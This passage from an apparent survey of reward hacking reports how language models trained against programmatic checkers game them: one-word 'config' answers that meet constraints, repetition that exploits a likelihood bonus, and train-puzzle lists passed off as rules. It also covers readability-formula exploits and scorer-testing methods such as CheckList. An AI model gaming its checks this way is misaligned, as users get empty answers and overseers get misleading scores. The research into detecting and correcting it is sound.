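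The length penalty later caused problems too. A caption five words longer than its reference loses 29% of its score, whether the reference has eight words or forty. Vedantam and colleagues had little reason to notice this because the captions they collected averaged about nine to eleven words. *CIDEr-R* (2021) replaced the penalty with one that allows larger length differences for longer references, and added a separate penalty for repetition.

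### Readability grades

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A medicine leaflet might say, "You can drive after taking this medicine unless it makes you sleepy." The sentence has 12 words and 18 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 4.68 + 17.70 − 15.59 = 6.8. Adding a full stop in the middle gives "You can drive after taking this medicine. Unless it makes you sleepy." The words are the same, but the average sentence length falls from 12 words to 6, and the grade falls to 4.5. Another full stop after "drive" lowers it to 3.7. The text is no clearer, and a hurried reader is now more likely to miss the warning.

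The Flesch-Kincaid formula's history explains why it has no protection against this. *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces its earliest ancestor to reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. Kincaid and colleagues fitted the current weights in 1975, using 531 members of the US Navy and 18 passages from training manuals. People had written all the passages, presumably in complete sentences, so a short sentence was a fair sign of simple writing.

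Tanprasert and Kauchak measured how much the formula can be manipulated. They took the output of five systems that rewrite news sentences in simpler language and altered between 10% and 100% of the sentences with six crude edits, such as inserting a full stop at a random place. They repeated each test 100 times and also computed two other common scores, BLEU and SARI. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences occur in a human simplification. SARI compares what the system added, kept and deleted with what the human did. The table gives the averages for Dress-Ls, which started with the highest BLEU and SARI scores.

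| Edit to every sentence | Grade (lower is better) | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Insert a full stop at random | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

SARI hardly changes, partly because "the" often occurs in the human version, so adding it can improve part of the score. BLEU does fall, but a developer wouldn't need to edit every sentence. Adding random full stops to just 10% of them lowers the readability grade to 4.54 and BLEU only to 0.233. That is enough to move Dress-Ls from third to first on the readability grade, and it stays first on the other two scores. A designer who hopes to protect one formula by adding another should check that exploits of the first worsen the score on the second.

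The researchers made these edits with hand-written rules after the systems had finished, so the experiment doesn't show that a model in training would discover them. But they point out that a system that splits sentences gets a better grade even if nobody intended to game the formula. They recommend reporting sentence length and syllables per word separately, so that readers can at least see how a system got its result.

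*Keep it Simple* (2021) made the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula part of the reward for a text simplifier because it was easy to compute. The researchers would also have considered the Lexile score, a commercial readability measure, but its code isn't public, so they could use it only to evaluate the finished texts by hand. This left them with a readability measure that the training had not targeted.

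The formula remained in use despite the criticism. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) cites Tanprasert and Kauchak and advises caution, but *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) used the grade as one of four measures for comparing simplifications by large language models.

### Rewarding the presence of a word

One of the simplest scoring rules gives a text one point if it contains a certain word. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used such rules to compare several ways of training GPT-2, an early language model. Nine of their 17 tasks required one specific word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks". Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics. The other four used trained classifiers, which are not rule-based.

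With plain reinforcement learning, GPT-2 soon reached the maximum reward, but its texts became repetitive, both within a single text and from one text to the next, and it moved very far from the original model. Every text that contains "amazing" earns the same point, so a sensible text scores no higher than nonsense that includes the word.

Khalifa and colleagues proposed a different target. Imagine drawing texts from GPT-2 and throwing away every one without "amazing". About one in a thousand would remain, and these would read like ordinary GPT-2 output that happens to include the word. In symbols, the target probability of a text x is

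p(x) = a(x) × b(x) / Z

where a(x) is the probability that GPT-2 gives the text, b(x) is 1 if it contains the word and 0 otherwise, and Z is the share of GPT-2's texts that contain it, here 0.001. Training samples texts from a working copy of the model and weights each one by a(x) × b(x) divided by the probability with which that copy wrote it. If the copy starts to overuse a sentence, the sentence's weight falls. Under plain reinforcement learning, the sentence would keep earning its full point.

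The formula also gives the smallest change that makes GPT-2 always include the word. The KL divergence between p and the original model, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, is log(1/Z), or about 6.9 for "amazing". Any divergence beyond that is a side effect of the training method.

In the experiments, the new method stayed closest to GPT-2 and produced the most diverse texts overall. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty came in between. It earned slightly more reward than the new method, but its texts were less varied and its training was less stable. However, some of the new method's texts still lacked the required word when the researchers stopped training after 30,000 steps.

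These results are averages over all 17 tasks, including the four with classifiers, and quality was measured automatically. The paper's most striking examples also come from a classifier, which rewarded "very positive" texts. Plain reinforcement learning produced phrases like "high quality performance high quality performance product", while the model with the KL penalty wrote the same sentence of thanks for supporting journalism in 4,418 of 10,000 samples. Both outputs resemble the repeated "great" that maximises VADER's score, but they are not direct evidence about word rules.

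### A résumé scorer that rejected too many people

A more recent case comes from recruitment, where employers have long filtered applications by keywords. In *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025) tried to get a small language model to judge résumés more flexibly. They first trained it on labelled examples, then applied GRPO with a hand-written reward. Correctly selecting or rejecting the candidate carried 40% of the weight. The model's numerical score, the match between the candidate's skills and the job, and the candidate's experience carried 20% each.

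They trained the judge, not the applicants, so the reward hacking they report has nothing to do with keyword stuffing. In early runs with harsh penalties, the model rejected too many candidates. The paper doesn't report the early penalties or how many good candidates the model rejected, but the final reward shows how such a bias can arise. Selecting a qualified candidate earns +2 and rejecting one earns −2, while selecting an unqualified candidate earns −1 and rejecting one earns 0. If the model gives a candidate probability q of being qualified, selecting has an expected reward of 2q − (1 − q) and rejecting has −2q, so selecting is better when q is above 20%. If the penalty for selecting an unqualified candidate were −12 instead of −1, the threshold would be 75%, and a model that was unsure about most candidates would reject most of them.

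On this reading, the model responded sensibly to penalties that didn't match what the researchers wanted, rather than finding a loophole in a text rule. Whether one calls that reward hacking or a badly chosen reward, the designer can find the mismatch with the same arithmetic before training starts.

Jain and colleagues solved the problem with milder penalties, a very low learning rate, a KL penalty and only 337 training steps. On 104 test cases, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, a difference of two résumés. All of the data came from computer templates, so it is hard to say how the model would do with real applicants. By the published weights, the reward could range from −1.4 to +1.4, and it averaged only −0.03 at the end of training, so the study provides little evidence of what stronger optimisation would have done.

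### Companies that wrote for a word list

People can also optimise for a formula once they know it affects them. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words grouped by their tone in financial documents, including a list of negative words. Investment firms and academics soon built the lists into programs that read company reports. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked whether companies then changed how they wrote.

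The researchers studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, with 324,607 reports in the main sample. The commission's server logs show who downloaded each report. The researchers classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. By this definition, machines accounted for 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. For each new report, they used downloads of the company's reports over roughly the previous year to estimate how many machine readers the company could expect.

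The test compares companies in the top third for expected machine downloads with companies in the bottom third. At the same time, it compares the new list with the Harvard dictionary, an older and more general list that researchers had long used to measure tone. If companies were simply becoming more cheerful, they should have cut negative words from both lists. But if they were writing for the new programs, those with many machine readers should have avoided mainly the words on the new list, and only after its publication.

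The data follow the second pattern. Up to 2010, the gap between the two measures moved in parallel for both groups of companies. After 2011, the companies with many machine readers used fewer words from the new negative list relative to the others, while the Harvard measure shows no such break. The room for change was small in absolute terms, since only 1.63 of every 100 words in the average report were on the new list. These companies also began to avoid words on the new litigious, uncertain and modal ("could", "must") lists.

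When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, reports were up to 0.24 standard deviations easier for a program to process, for example because tables carried the right tags. Downloads by other readers had no meaningful relation to this ease of processing. Making reports easier for programs to process is harmless, since better tables help everyone. Avoiding listed words is more worrying because it can make the tone measure less informative about the company.

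Other explanations are possible. Companies with many machine readers tend to be larger and more heavily traded, and they may have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis. A real drop in bad news could also show up more clearly in the new list than in the Harvard dictionary, which counts routine financial words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative. The researchers' controls for profitability, growth, stock returns and other factors, along with the parallel trends before 2011, make these explanations less likely but don't rule them out. In the journal version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) add a second event, the release of the language model BERT in 2018. They also find a stronger effect at companies that need outside financing or face less risk of being sued, as one would expect if managers weigh the benefits of a better tone against the risks.

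The timing and the two comparisons make deliberate word choice the most plausible explanation, but they don't show that the new wording misled anyone. A manager who writes "challenge" instead of "loss" may be keeping a program from detecting bad news that human readers still fully understand.

### Essays written to fool a grader

Students whose essays are graded by software also have a reason to write for the scorer. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of a writing programme at MIT, built BABEL with a group of students. The program turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words, and commercial essay scorers gave such essays high marks. These scorers are only partly rule-based, because they typically combine hand-designed features, such as length and vocabulary, using weights fitted to human grades.

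Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate schools, pointed out that a human also grades each GRE essay. Its researchers later developed a filter that detects nonsense essays generated by the BABEL program. This is a reasonable defence of the exam but a weaker one of the scorer, because the protection comes from a human reader and a filter built for one known program. If a designer trained a model on the essay score alone, no human reader would be there to catch the nonsense.

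### From human writers to trained models

Apart from the résumé reward, these formulas failed because they were incomplete. ROUGE correctly counted shared words, and Flesch-Kincaid correctly registered shorter sentences, but the text got worse in ways the formulas did not measure, such as leaving sentences unfinished. This damage would be easy to overlook if the formula were the only check. In the summarisation study, ROUGE rose on every count, and only human raters detected that the summaries had become worse.

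The cases with human writers are good evidence that people respond to a published rule, but a poor guide to how far a trained model would go. A listed company files four of these reports a year and gets only indirect feedback on how programs scored them, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero received a score for each of about 5.3 million answers in one training run. Managers also have reason to stop at changing the wording, because investors read the reports and courts punish misleading ones. A model in training has no such restraint unless the designer builds one into the reward or limits the training in some other way.

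Cases in which people gamed a formula can also make an exploit look easier for a model to learn than it is. A company's lawyer can read the word list and quickly remove the listed words. Perelman knew roughly what essay scorers measured and used that knowledge to build BABEL. A model that learns only from its reward has to produce an exploit by chance at least once before training can reinforce it, and it may never do so if the exploit is rare enough under its starting distribution.

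## What happens when language models are trained against programmatic checkers

The gap between the check and the intended quality is easy to see in instruction following. Each training prompt combines a request, such as "Explain what this function does", with one or more constraints on the form of the answer, such as "Use no word more than five times". Code can count words but can't judge the explanation, so the reward is the share of constraints met. An answer that meets two out of three gets 0.67, regardless of what it says about the function.

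Two benchmarks measure how well models follow instructions that code can check. IFEval, from 2023, has 25 types of constraint, each with a short Python function that checks it. By 2025 even small models scored above 80% on it, so *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 test prompts. One of the harder constraints requires two statements for every question. Pyatkin and colleagues use the IFBench constraints only for testing and train models on the IFEval constraints plus 29 new ones. They call reinforcement learning on such checks IF-RLVR.

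### Early reports of over-optimisation

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and used constraint checks alongside maths problems. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but did worse elsewhere. The final 8-billion-parameter model, taken from an earlier point in training, scored 82.4. The researchers also read outputs from the constraint runs and found over-optimised text in some of the runs that had moved furthest.

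Pyatkin and colleagues trained more heavily on the constraints, starting from a Tülu 3 model taken just before its RLVR stage. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Maths and general knowledge scores fell by only 1 to 2.5 points.

In one of their examples, which illustrates the AlpacaEval figure, the model must work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response must also contain at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of "interview" and six highlighted passages. The model just repeats the keywords and "interview" in bold, over and over, with no calculation.

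To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. An answer that earned any reward from the constraint checks gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, so most of the IFBench gain was lost. The Tülu 3 researchers had tried something similar on maths problems and advised against it because the reward model's scores mainly added noise. The two findings are compatible because a correct final answer covers most of what a maths problem requires, whereas the constraint checks don't test whether an answer fulfils the request itself.

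### Empty answers with full marks

The fullest study of the problem so far, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026), first looked at finished models. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer dealt with the request on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a proper explanation, which got an average of 9.33. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This answer got 2.00 for quality but full marks from the checker.

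All the models in this comparison answered the requests well when no constraint was added. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. Someone who chose a model by its IFBench score could therefore end up with a worse one. This is a practical risk because Artificial Analysis, a widely used comparison site, measures instruction following only by whether models meet the constraints on IFBench.

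Finished models differ in many ways, so a pattern among them doesn't show what caused it. OLMo 3, a family of open models, allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version meets more constraints but gives worse answers. The RLVR stage also included other tasks, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause.

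Yoon and colleagues then trained models themselves, with the constraint checks as the only task reward. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and the Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin's group had used. The training data contained 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench across the five settings rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in every setting, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

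The trained models' answers could satisfy the checker without completing the task. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote only "config". When asked to define four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, it wrote the four names with "!?!?" between them. The untrained model had defined all four forms but ignored the format.

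Some loss of quality might be unavoidable when a model obeys a constraint. If a user wants a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible answer won't be a very good summary. It's unclear how much of the average fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is due to this and how much to reward hacking, because the untrained models failed most of the constraints and so didn't lose quality by obeying them.

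Prompts on which the model met the constraints both before and after training are a better guide, because the untrained model had already found an answer that passed, so the constraints didn't force quality down. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, it fell by 2.05 points, and an unknown part of that drop may come from meeting the constraints.

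### A likelihood bonus, and how a model exploited it

Yoon and colleagues derive their remedy, CALIF, from Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. The probability of y given both x and c is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraints, and the checker is used as a proxy for it. The second term, which the usual reward leaves out, is how likely the answer would be if the user had made only the request. "Config" does very well on the first term and badly on the second, since hardly anyone would answer a request for an explanation that way. With a checker that returns 0 or 1, the formula describes the original model's outputs with the ones that fail the check removed, which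 is the same kind of target that Khalifa and colleagues used for GPT-2 and "amazing".

The obvious fix is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues used the average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or part of a word). This is the average logarithm of the probability that the model from before training gives to each next token as it reads the request and the answer. A value of −1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22%, and values closer to 0 mean more predictable text. They gave answers that passed at least one check a bonus of up to 0.1, which grew with this likelihood.

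The model exploited the bonus by repeating itself. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict. Suppose a 100-token answer without repetition has an average log-likelihood of −1.5 per token. If the model adds 400 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each, the average rises to (−150 − 40) / 500 = −0.38. In the experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, the answers became more than three times as long, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than without the bonus.

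The extra reward for this was tiny. Under the bonus formula, a rise from −1.50 to −0.68 adds about 0.03, while meeting a single constraint adds at least 0.2. GRPO still reinforces such a small difference when all the answers in a group meet the same constraints.

CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The researchers compute how likely each of these answers is given the request alone, which produces a lower bound ℓ₀ from the constrained answer and an upper bound ℓ₁ from the unconstrained one. During training, the reward for an answer with log-likelihood ℓ is

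- the share of constraints met, if ℓ is below ℓ₀;
- the same share plus 0.1, if ℓ is between the bounds and the answer meets at least one constraint;
- zero, if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no answer gets the bonus, and anything above ℓ₁ still gets 0. For a prompt with bounds of −2.0 and −1.0, a one-word answer at −6 that meets every constraint gets 1.0, a real answer at −1.4 that also meets them gets 1.1, and a repetitive text at −0.3 gets 0.

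The table gives the results for the 1.7-billion model without a reasoning phase, including versions of CALIF with one of the bounds removed.

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and plain likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
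| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the empty answers come back, because they get the bonus too. Without the upper bound, the answers get longer and more predictable, though the damage is smaller than with the plain bonus.

Averaged over all five settings, CALIF reached a constraint satisfaction of 34.64% and a quality of 4.59. It protected quality, but it raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.66 points, less than half of the 17.95 points from the checks alone. Some of the difference came from worthless answers like "config", but the averages don't show how much. A stronger KL penalty did worse than CALIF in the one setting where Yoon and colleagues compared them. When the penalty was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction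 rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

CALIF reduces the incentive for the exploit but does not eliminate it. When a request has two constraints, an empty answer that meets both still gets 1.0, while a good answer that meets only one gets at most 0.6. The method also relies on the original model answering the request well, because that model's answers set the bounds. CALIF is also not purely rule-based, since the likelihoods come from a neural network.

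### How far to trust the quality scores

One language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave all the quality scores in the training experiments, and the study has no human ratings to compare them with. This judge rates each answer against the request with its constraints removed, so it might mark down an oddity that the user asked for. It also gives credit for depth, which could favour long answers.

These biases probably don't explain the main result. CALIF's model scored 6 for defining the four musical forms in the "!?!?" format, while the untrained model scored 5 for an answer in ordinary prose. The plain likelihood bonus produced the longest answers and the lowest scores. A coarse judge is also enough to recognize that "config" doesn't explain a function. The exact size of the fall is less certain, and the difference between 4.51 and 4.59 is too small to show that CALIF improves quality.

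Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks with more detailed rubrics that cover content as well as form. Models trained with CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the checks alone did so in 14. CALIF lost to training on the checks alone in four comparisons, all on a measure of output format, which is closest to what the checks test.

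They also trained two of the models using a language model judge's quality ratings instead of the likelihood range. Quality was higher than with CALIF in three of four cases, though the same judge prompt was used in training and evaluation. Constraint satisfaction was lower in all four cases. Such a judge has to rate every answer during training, as does IntentCheck, a similar test of whether an answer serves the user's purpose.

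### Effects on tasks without constraints

Training on constraint checks can also change how a model approaches other work. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on constraints and gave them competition maths problems, with up to 32 attempts at each problem. As training went on, the models more often opened with an answer instead of a derivation, and they solved a smaller share of the problems at least once. Changing only the opening of a response changed the chance of success, so answering straight away is at least part of the cause of the decline. This habit resembles the shortening that Yoon and colleagues observed, although nothing in the maths problems rewarded a short answer.

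The habit then hindered later training. GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. When Wei and colleagues switched a constraint-trained model to maths, the share of such problems fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. By then the model solved 47.7% of the problems on every attempt and 50.8% on none.

Maths training also affected constraint following. On IFEval, it raised one model's average success rate by 6.5 percentage points but lowered the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts by 9.8 points. Neither effect is strictly reward hacking, since nobody meant the reward for one task to measure the other. A designer who looks only at the trained task would miss both effects. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures may be partly due to chance.

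### Lists where the task asked for a rule

In Helff and colleagues' toy train puzzles, the checker accepts both a general rule about red cars and a list such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". Comparing the text with a reference solution wouldn't help much, because the same logical rule can be written in many ways.

Helff and colleagues distinguished the rule from the list by renaming the objects. In the two-train example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, while the colours and directions stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on closed models.

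Renaming caught some answers that a human reader might have accepted. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. This has the form of a rule, but it identifies the trains one by one through their cars. But renaming can catch only answers that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its particular mix of colours and lengths, and that answer would pass both tests without being a useful rule for new trains.

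Each model got 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, took 368 shortcuts, while GPT-5 took only 4. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Over 90% of all shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks. Eight models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR took none.

Being unable to find the rule may lead some models to fall back on a list, but it isn't enough to produce the behaviour. GPT-5 nano solved just 3% of the 250 hardest tasks and gave shortcuts on 184 of them, while GPT-4o solved 1% and gave no shortcuts. RLVR isn't enough either. OLMo-3 32B, which had RLVR, gave no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, gave 13. The researchers also had to presume the training method for OpenAI's models.

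Helff and colleagues found more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by the renaming test. In the copy trained with the original checker, scores on both tests rose together until about step 250. Then the original checker's score kept rising while the renaming test's score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the copy trained with the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

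The exploit therefore appeared only after the model had really improved, and a designer who stopped the test at step 200 would not have seen it. The experiment used one small model and one type of puzzle, so it doesn't show when an exploit would appear with other models or tasks.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

Audits such as the one of SWE-bench Verified have shown that many test suites accept wrong programs, but not how much harm this does in training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in an experiment, with the main hypothesis and analysis fixed in advance. The hypothesis was that leaky tests would reduce ability on new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points.

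The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 additional tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 problems, rewarding programs for passing the original tests in one arm and the additional tests in the other. The arms were otherwise identical, each with five training runs of 400 steps and no KL penalty. Zhang then evaluated both arms on 292 new problems using the more thorough MBPP+ tests.

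The model trained with the leaky tests ended up 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. The experiment thus supported the hypothesis and showed no clear loss of ability. The leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points compared with the other arm. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is not a clear increase.

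A program that fails the additional tests isn't necessarily wrong, because some of those tests are defective. Zhang used written rules to review all 2,821 recorded cases and classified 47.57% as real errors, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. Under an earlier version of the rules, the figure was 68.84%. This part of the study was exploratory, and language models did much of the coding, analysis and writing, although Zhang made the decision on each task in the audit.

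The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the tests. It was already producing the same kinds of wrong output before training, and the leaky tests accepted it. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. Zhang could also predict which problems would leak by sampling 16 programs per problem from the model before training. On problems with at least one leak in this sample, 45.9% of rewarded programs later failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

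Two other small models showed the same link between early and later leaks, and a substantial share of real errors. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps to see whether the exploitation would grow. It didn't grow in either model, although the test could easily have missed a moderate increase in one of them, Llama-3.2-1B.

The null result is informative but narrow. Both arms improved by only about two points on the new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain. In the Qwen model, the leaky arm also gained 1.60 points less on new problems whose original tests leaked, but one of the other models showed the opposite. The study used short problems and small models, so it gives little reason to expect the same result from a large model that works on a software project for hours and can edit the tests.

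### Why the losses differ so much

The measures of quality have different units, so the table allows only a rough comparison.

| Training | What the check leaves out | Effect on the score | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, Tülu 3 (Pyatkin and colleagues) | The request | IFBench +19.1 points | AlpacaEval 2 −12.2 points |
| Constraints, five settings (Yoon and colleagues) | The request | IFBench +17.95 points | −1.55 on a scale from 1 to 10 |
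| Train puzzles (Helff and colleagues) | Whether the rule is general | 3.5 of 10 points above the renaming test | Stopped improving |
| Python problems (Zhang) | Inputs that the tests don't cover | 8.37 points above the stricter tests | −0.20 points, not clearly different from zero |

Nearly all of these exploits come from incomplete checks rather than faulty ones. "Config" does use no word more than five times, and the lists of trains are correct. The flower shop answer may be a partial exception, because its check seems to have accepted single bold words as highlighted passages, which is arguably a fault. Some of the additional MBPP tests are clearly faulty, but they reject correct programs, so they can't reward wrong ones. The best evidence of damage from faulty checks in actual training still comes from the errors that Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted.

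The type of fault therefore doesn't explain why Zhang found so little damage. A more likely reason is that a correct program usually earned the same reward as a wrong one that passed the tests. When both occur in a group, GRPO doesn't favor the wrong one. It pushes towards wrong programs only when they are the only ones that pass, which was the case in 11.9% of the groups with any passing program. The gaps in the tests also differ from problem to problem, so a mistake that passes on one problem usually fails on the next.

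Constraint checks can put a good answer at a disadvantage. If a word may appear at most five times, each sentence of explanation is another chance to exceed the limit, so leaving out the explanation makes the check easier to pass on many different requests. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found both the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality on constraints about individual words, on which the untrained models did worst. The train puzzles fall in between, because a general rule and a list earn the same reward, but the list is much easier to find on a hard puzzle.

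## Testing a scorer before anything is optimised against it

Submitting the answer "config" to a constraint checker before training would have shown that the checker accepts it. Such tests need few resources compared with a training run, and it makes sense to begin with those that need the least preparation. Paired tests come first because they need no labelled examples. Next come cases with a known verdict, then error rates on a labelled sample, and finally a deliberate search for exploits, which takes computing time and human raters. If a scorer fails an early test, the designer should repair it before running the more demanding ones.

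### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester scores a text, changes it in a way that has a known effect on quality, and scores it again. The tester only needs to know how the two scores should compare, not the right score for either text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software engineering as part of a method called CheckList. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline, and the scorer fails if its output moves by more than a small tolerance. A directional test makes a change that should push the score one way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are sets of simple sentences with a known label. Most of its negation tests are of this type, such as checking that "The food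 is not poor" is scored as positive or neutral.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in 2019. These were learned models, but CheckList's tests use only inputs and outputs, so they also work on hand-written rules. Adding a negative phrase made Google's score more positive on 34.6% of tweets. All three services failed at least 90% of the test cases where the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

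Ordinary accuracy figures can hide such failures. BERT, a research model in the same comparison, was right on 91.5% of film-review sentences containing negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end.

The table gives a starting set for any scorer that is supposed to measure praise. Several rows adapt CheckList's airline sentences to restaurants.

| What changes | Original | Changed text | Score should be |
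|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral detail | The soup was good on Monday. | The soup was good on Tuesday. | The same |
| Spacing | Good food! | Good food ! | The same |
| Repetition | The food was great. | The food was great. The food was great. | No higher |
| Added criticism | The food was good. | The food was good. The waiter was rude. | Lower |
| Distant negation | I'd say the food was good. | I wouldn't say, having eaten here twice, that the food was good. | Negative |
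| Denied insult | The food was good. | The food was not horrible. | Clearly lower |
| Answer to a question | Was the food good? Yes. | Was the food good? No. | Lower |
| Whose opinion it is | I think the food is great. | My brother thinks the food is great, but I don't. | Lower |
| Keywords only | The staff were kind and the food was good. | Kind good staff food. | Lower |

VADER fails at least the tests for repetition and distant negation. For a designer who rewards praise, the most urgent failures are those where the changed text is worse but the score stays high.

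One sentence per row isn't enough, since a rule may handle "didn't" and miss "can't say I". CheckList uses templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and fills in every combination from word lists. In a small experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Participants without guidance found an average of 2.2 serious bugs. Those with a list of language skills to cover, such as negation and word order, found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The participants judged severity themselves, but a newcomer who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical results. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list, which is a good reason to write one before any test sentences.

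Paired tests also work on programmatic checkers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) automatically rewrote 4,990 correct maths answers, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it. Four widely used checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that kept the meaning. For one of them, the default setting of a popular library, 93% of the wrong rejections involved spaces and punctuation. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

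In Xin's audit, the checker that accepts off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards has an error rate of 16% on all off-by-one answers. The threshold isn't visible in that overall figure, so testers should break down results by type of change and type of answer. The same checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites. If a tester counts a crash as a rejection, a checker that crashes on every wrong answer appears to have no false positives.

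### Cases with a known verdict

For many tasks, someone has already written a correct solution, which can supply a whole set of test cases. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a benchmark in which AI agents do errands on a simulated phone with email, chat, a calendar and other apps. For every task, annotators recorded the shortest correct sequence of actions that change something, such as sending a message or adding an event. The checker tries to match each of these actions to one the agent took. Fixed rules check exact details, timing, and the order of actions that depend on each other. A language model judges whether free text, such as the body of an email, says the right thing.

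Froger and colleagues tested this checker by altering the correct sequences in ways they knew would keep them correct or make them wrong, then comparing each verdict with the expected one. By the checker's rules, an agent should still pass if it swaps two independent actions but fail if it replies to the wrong email.

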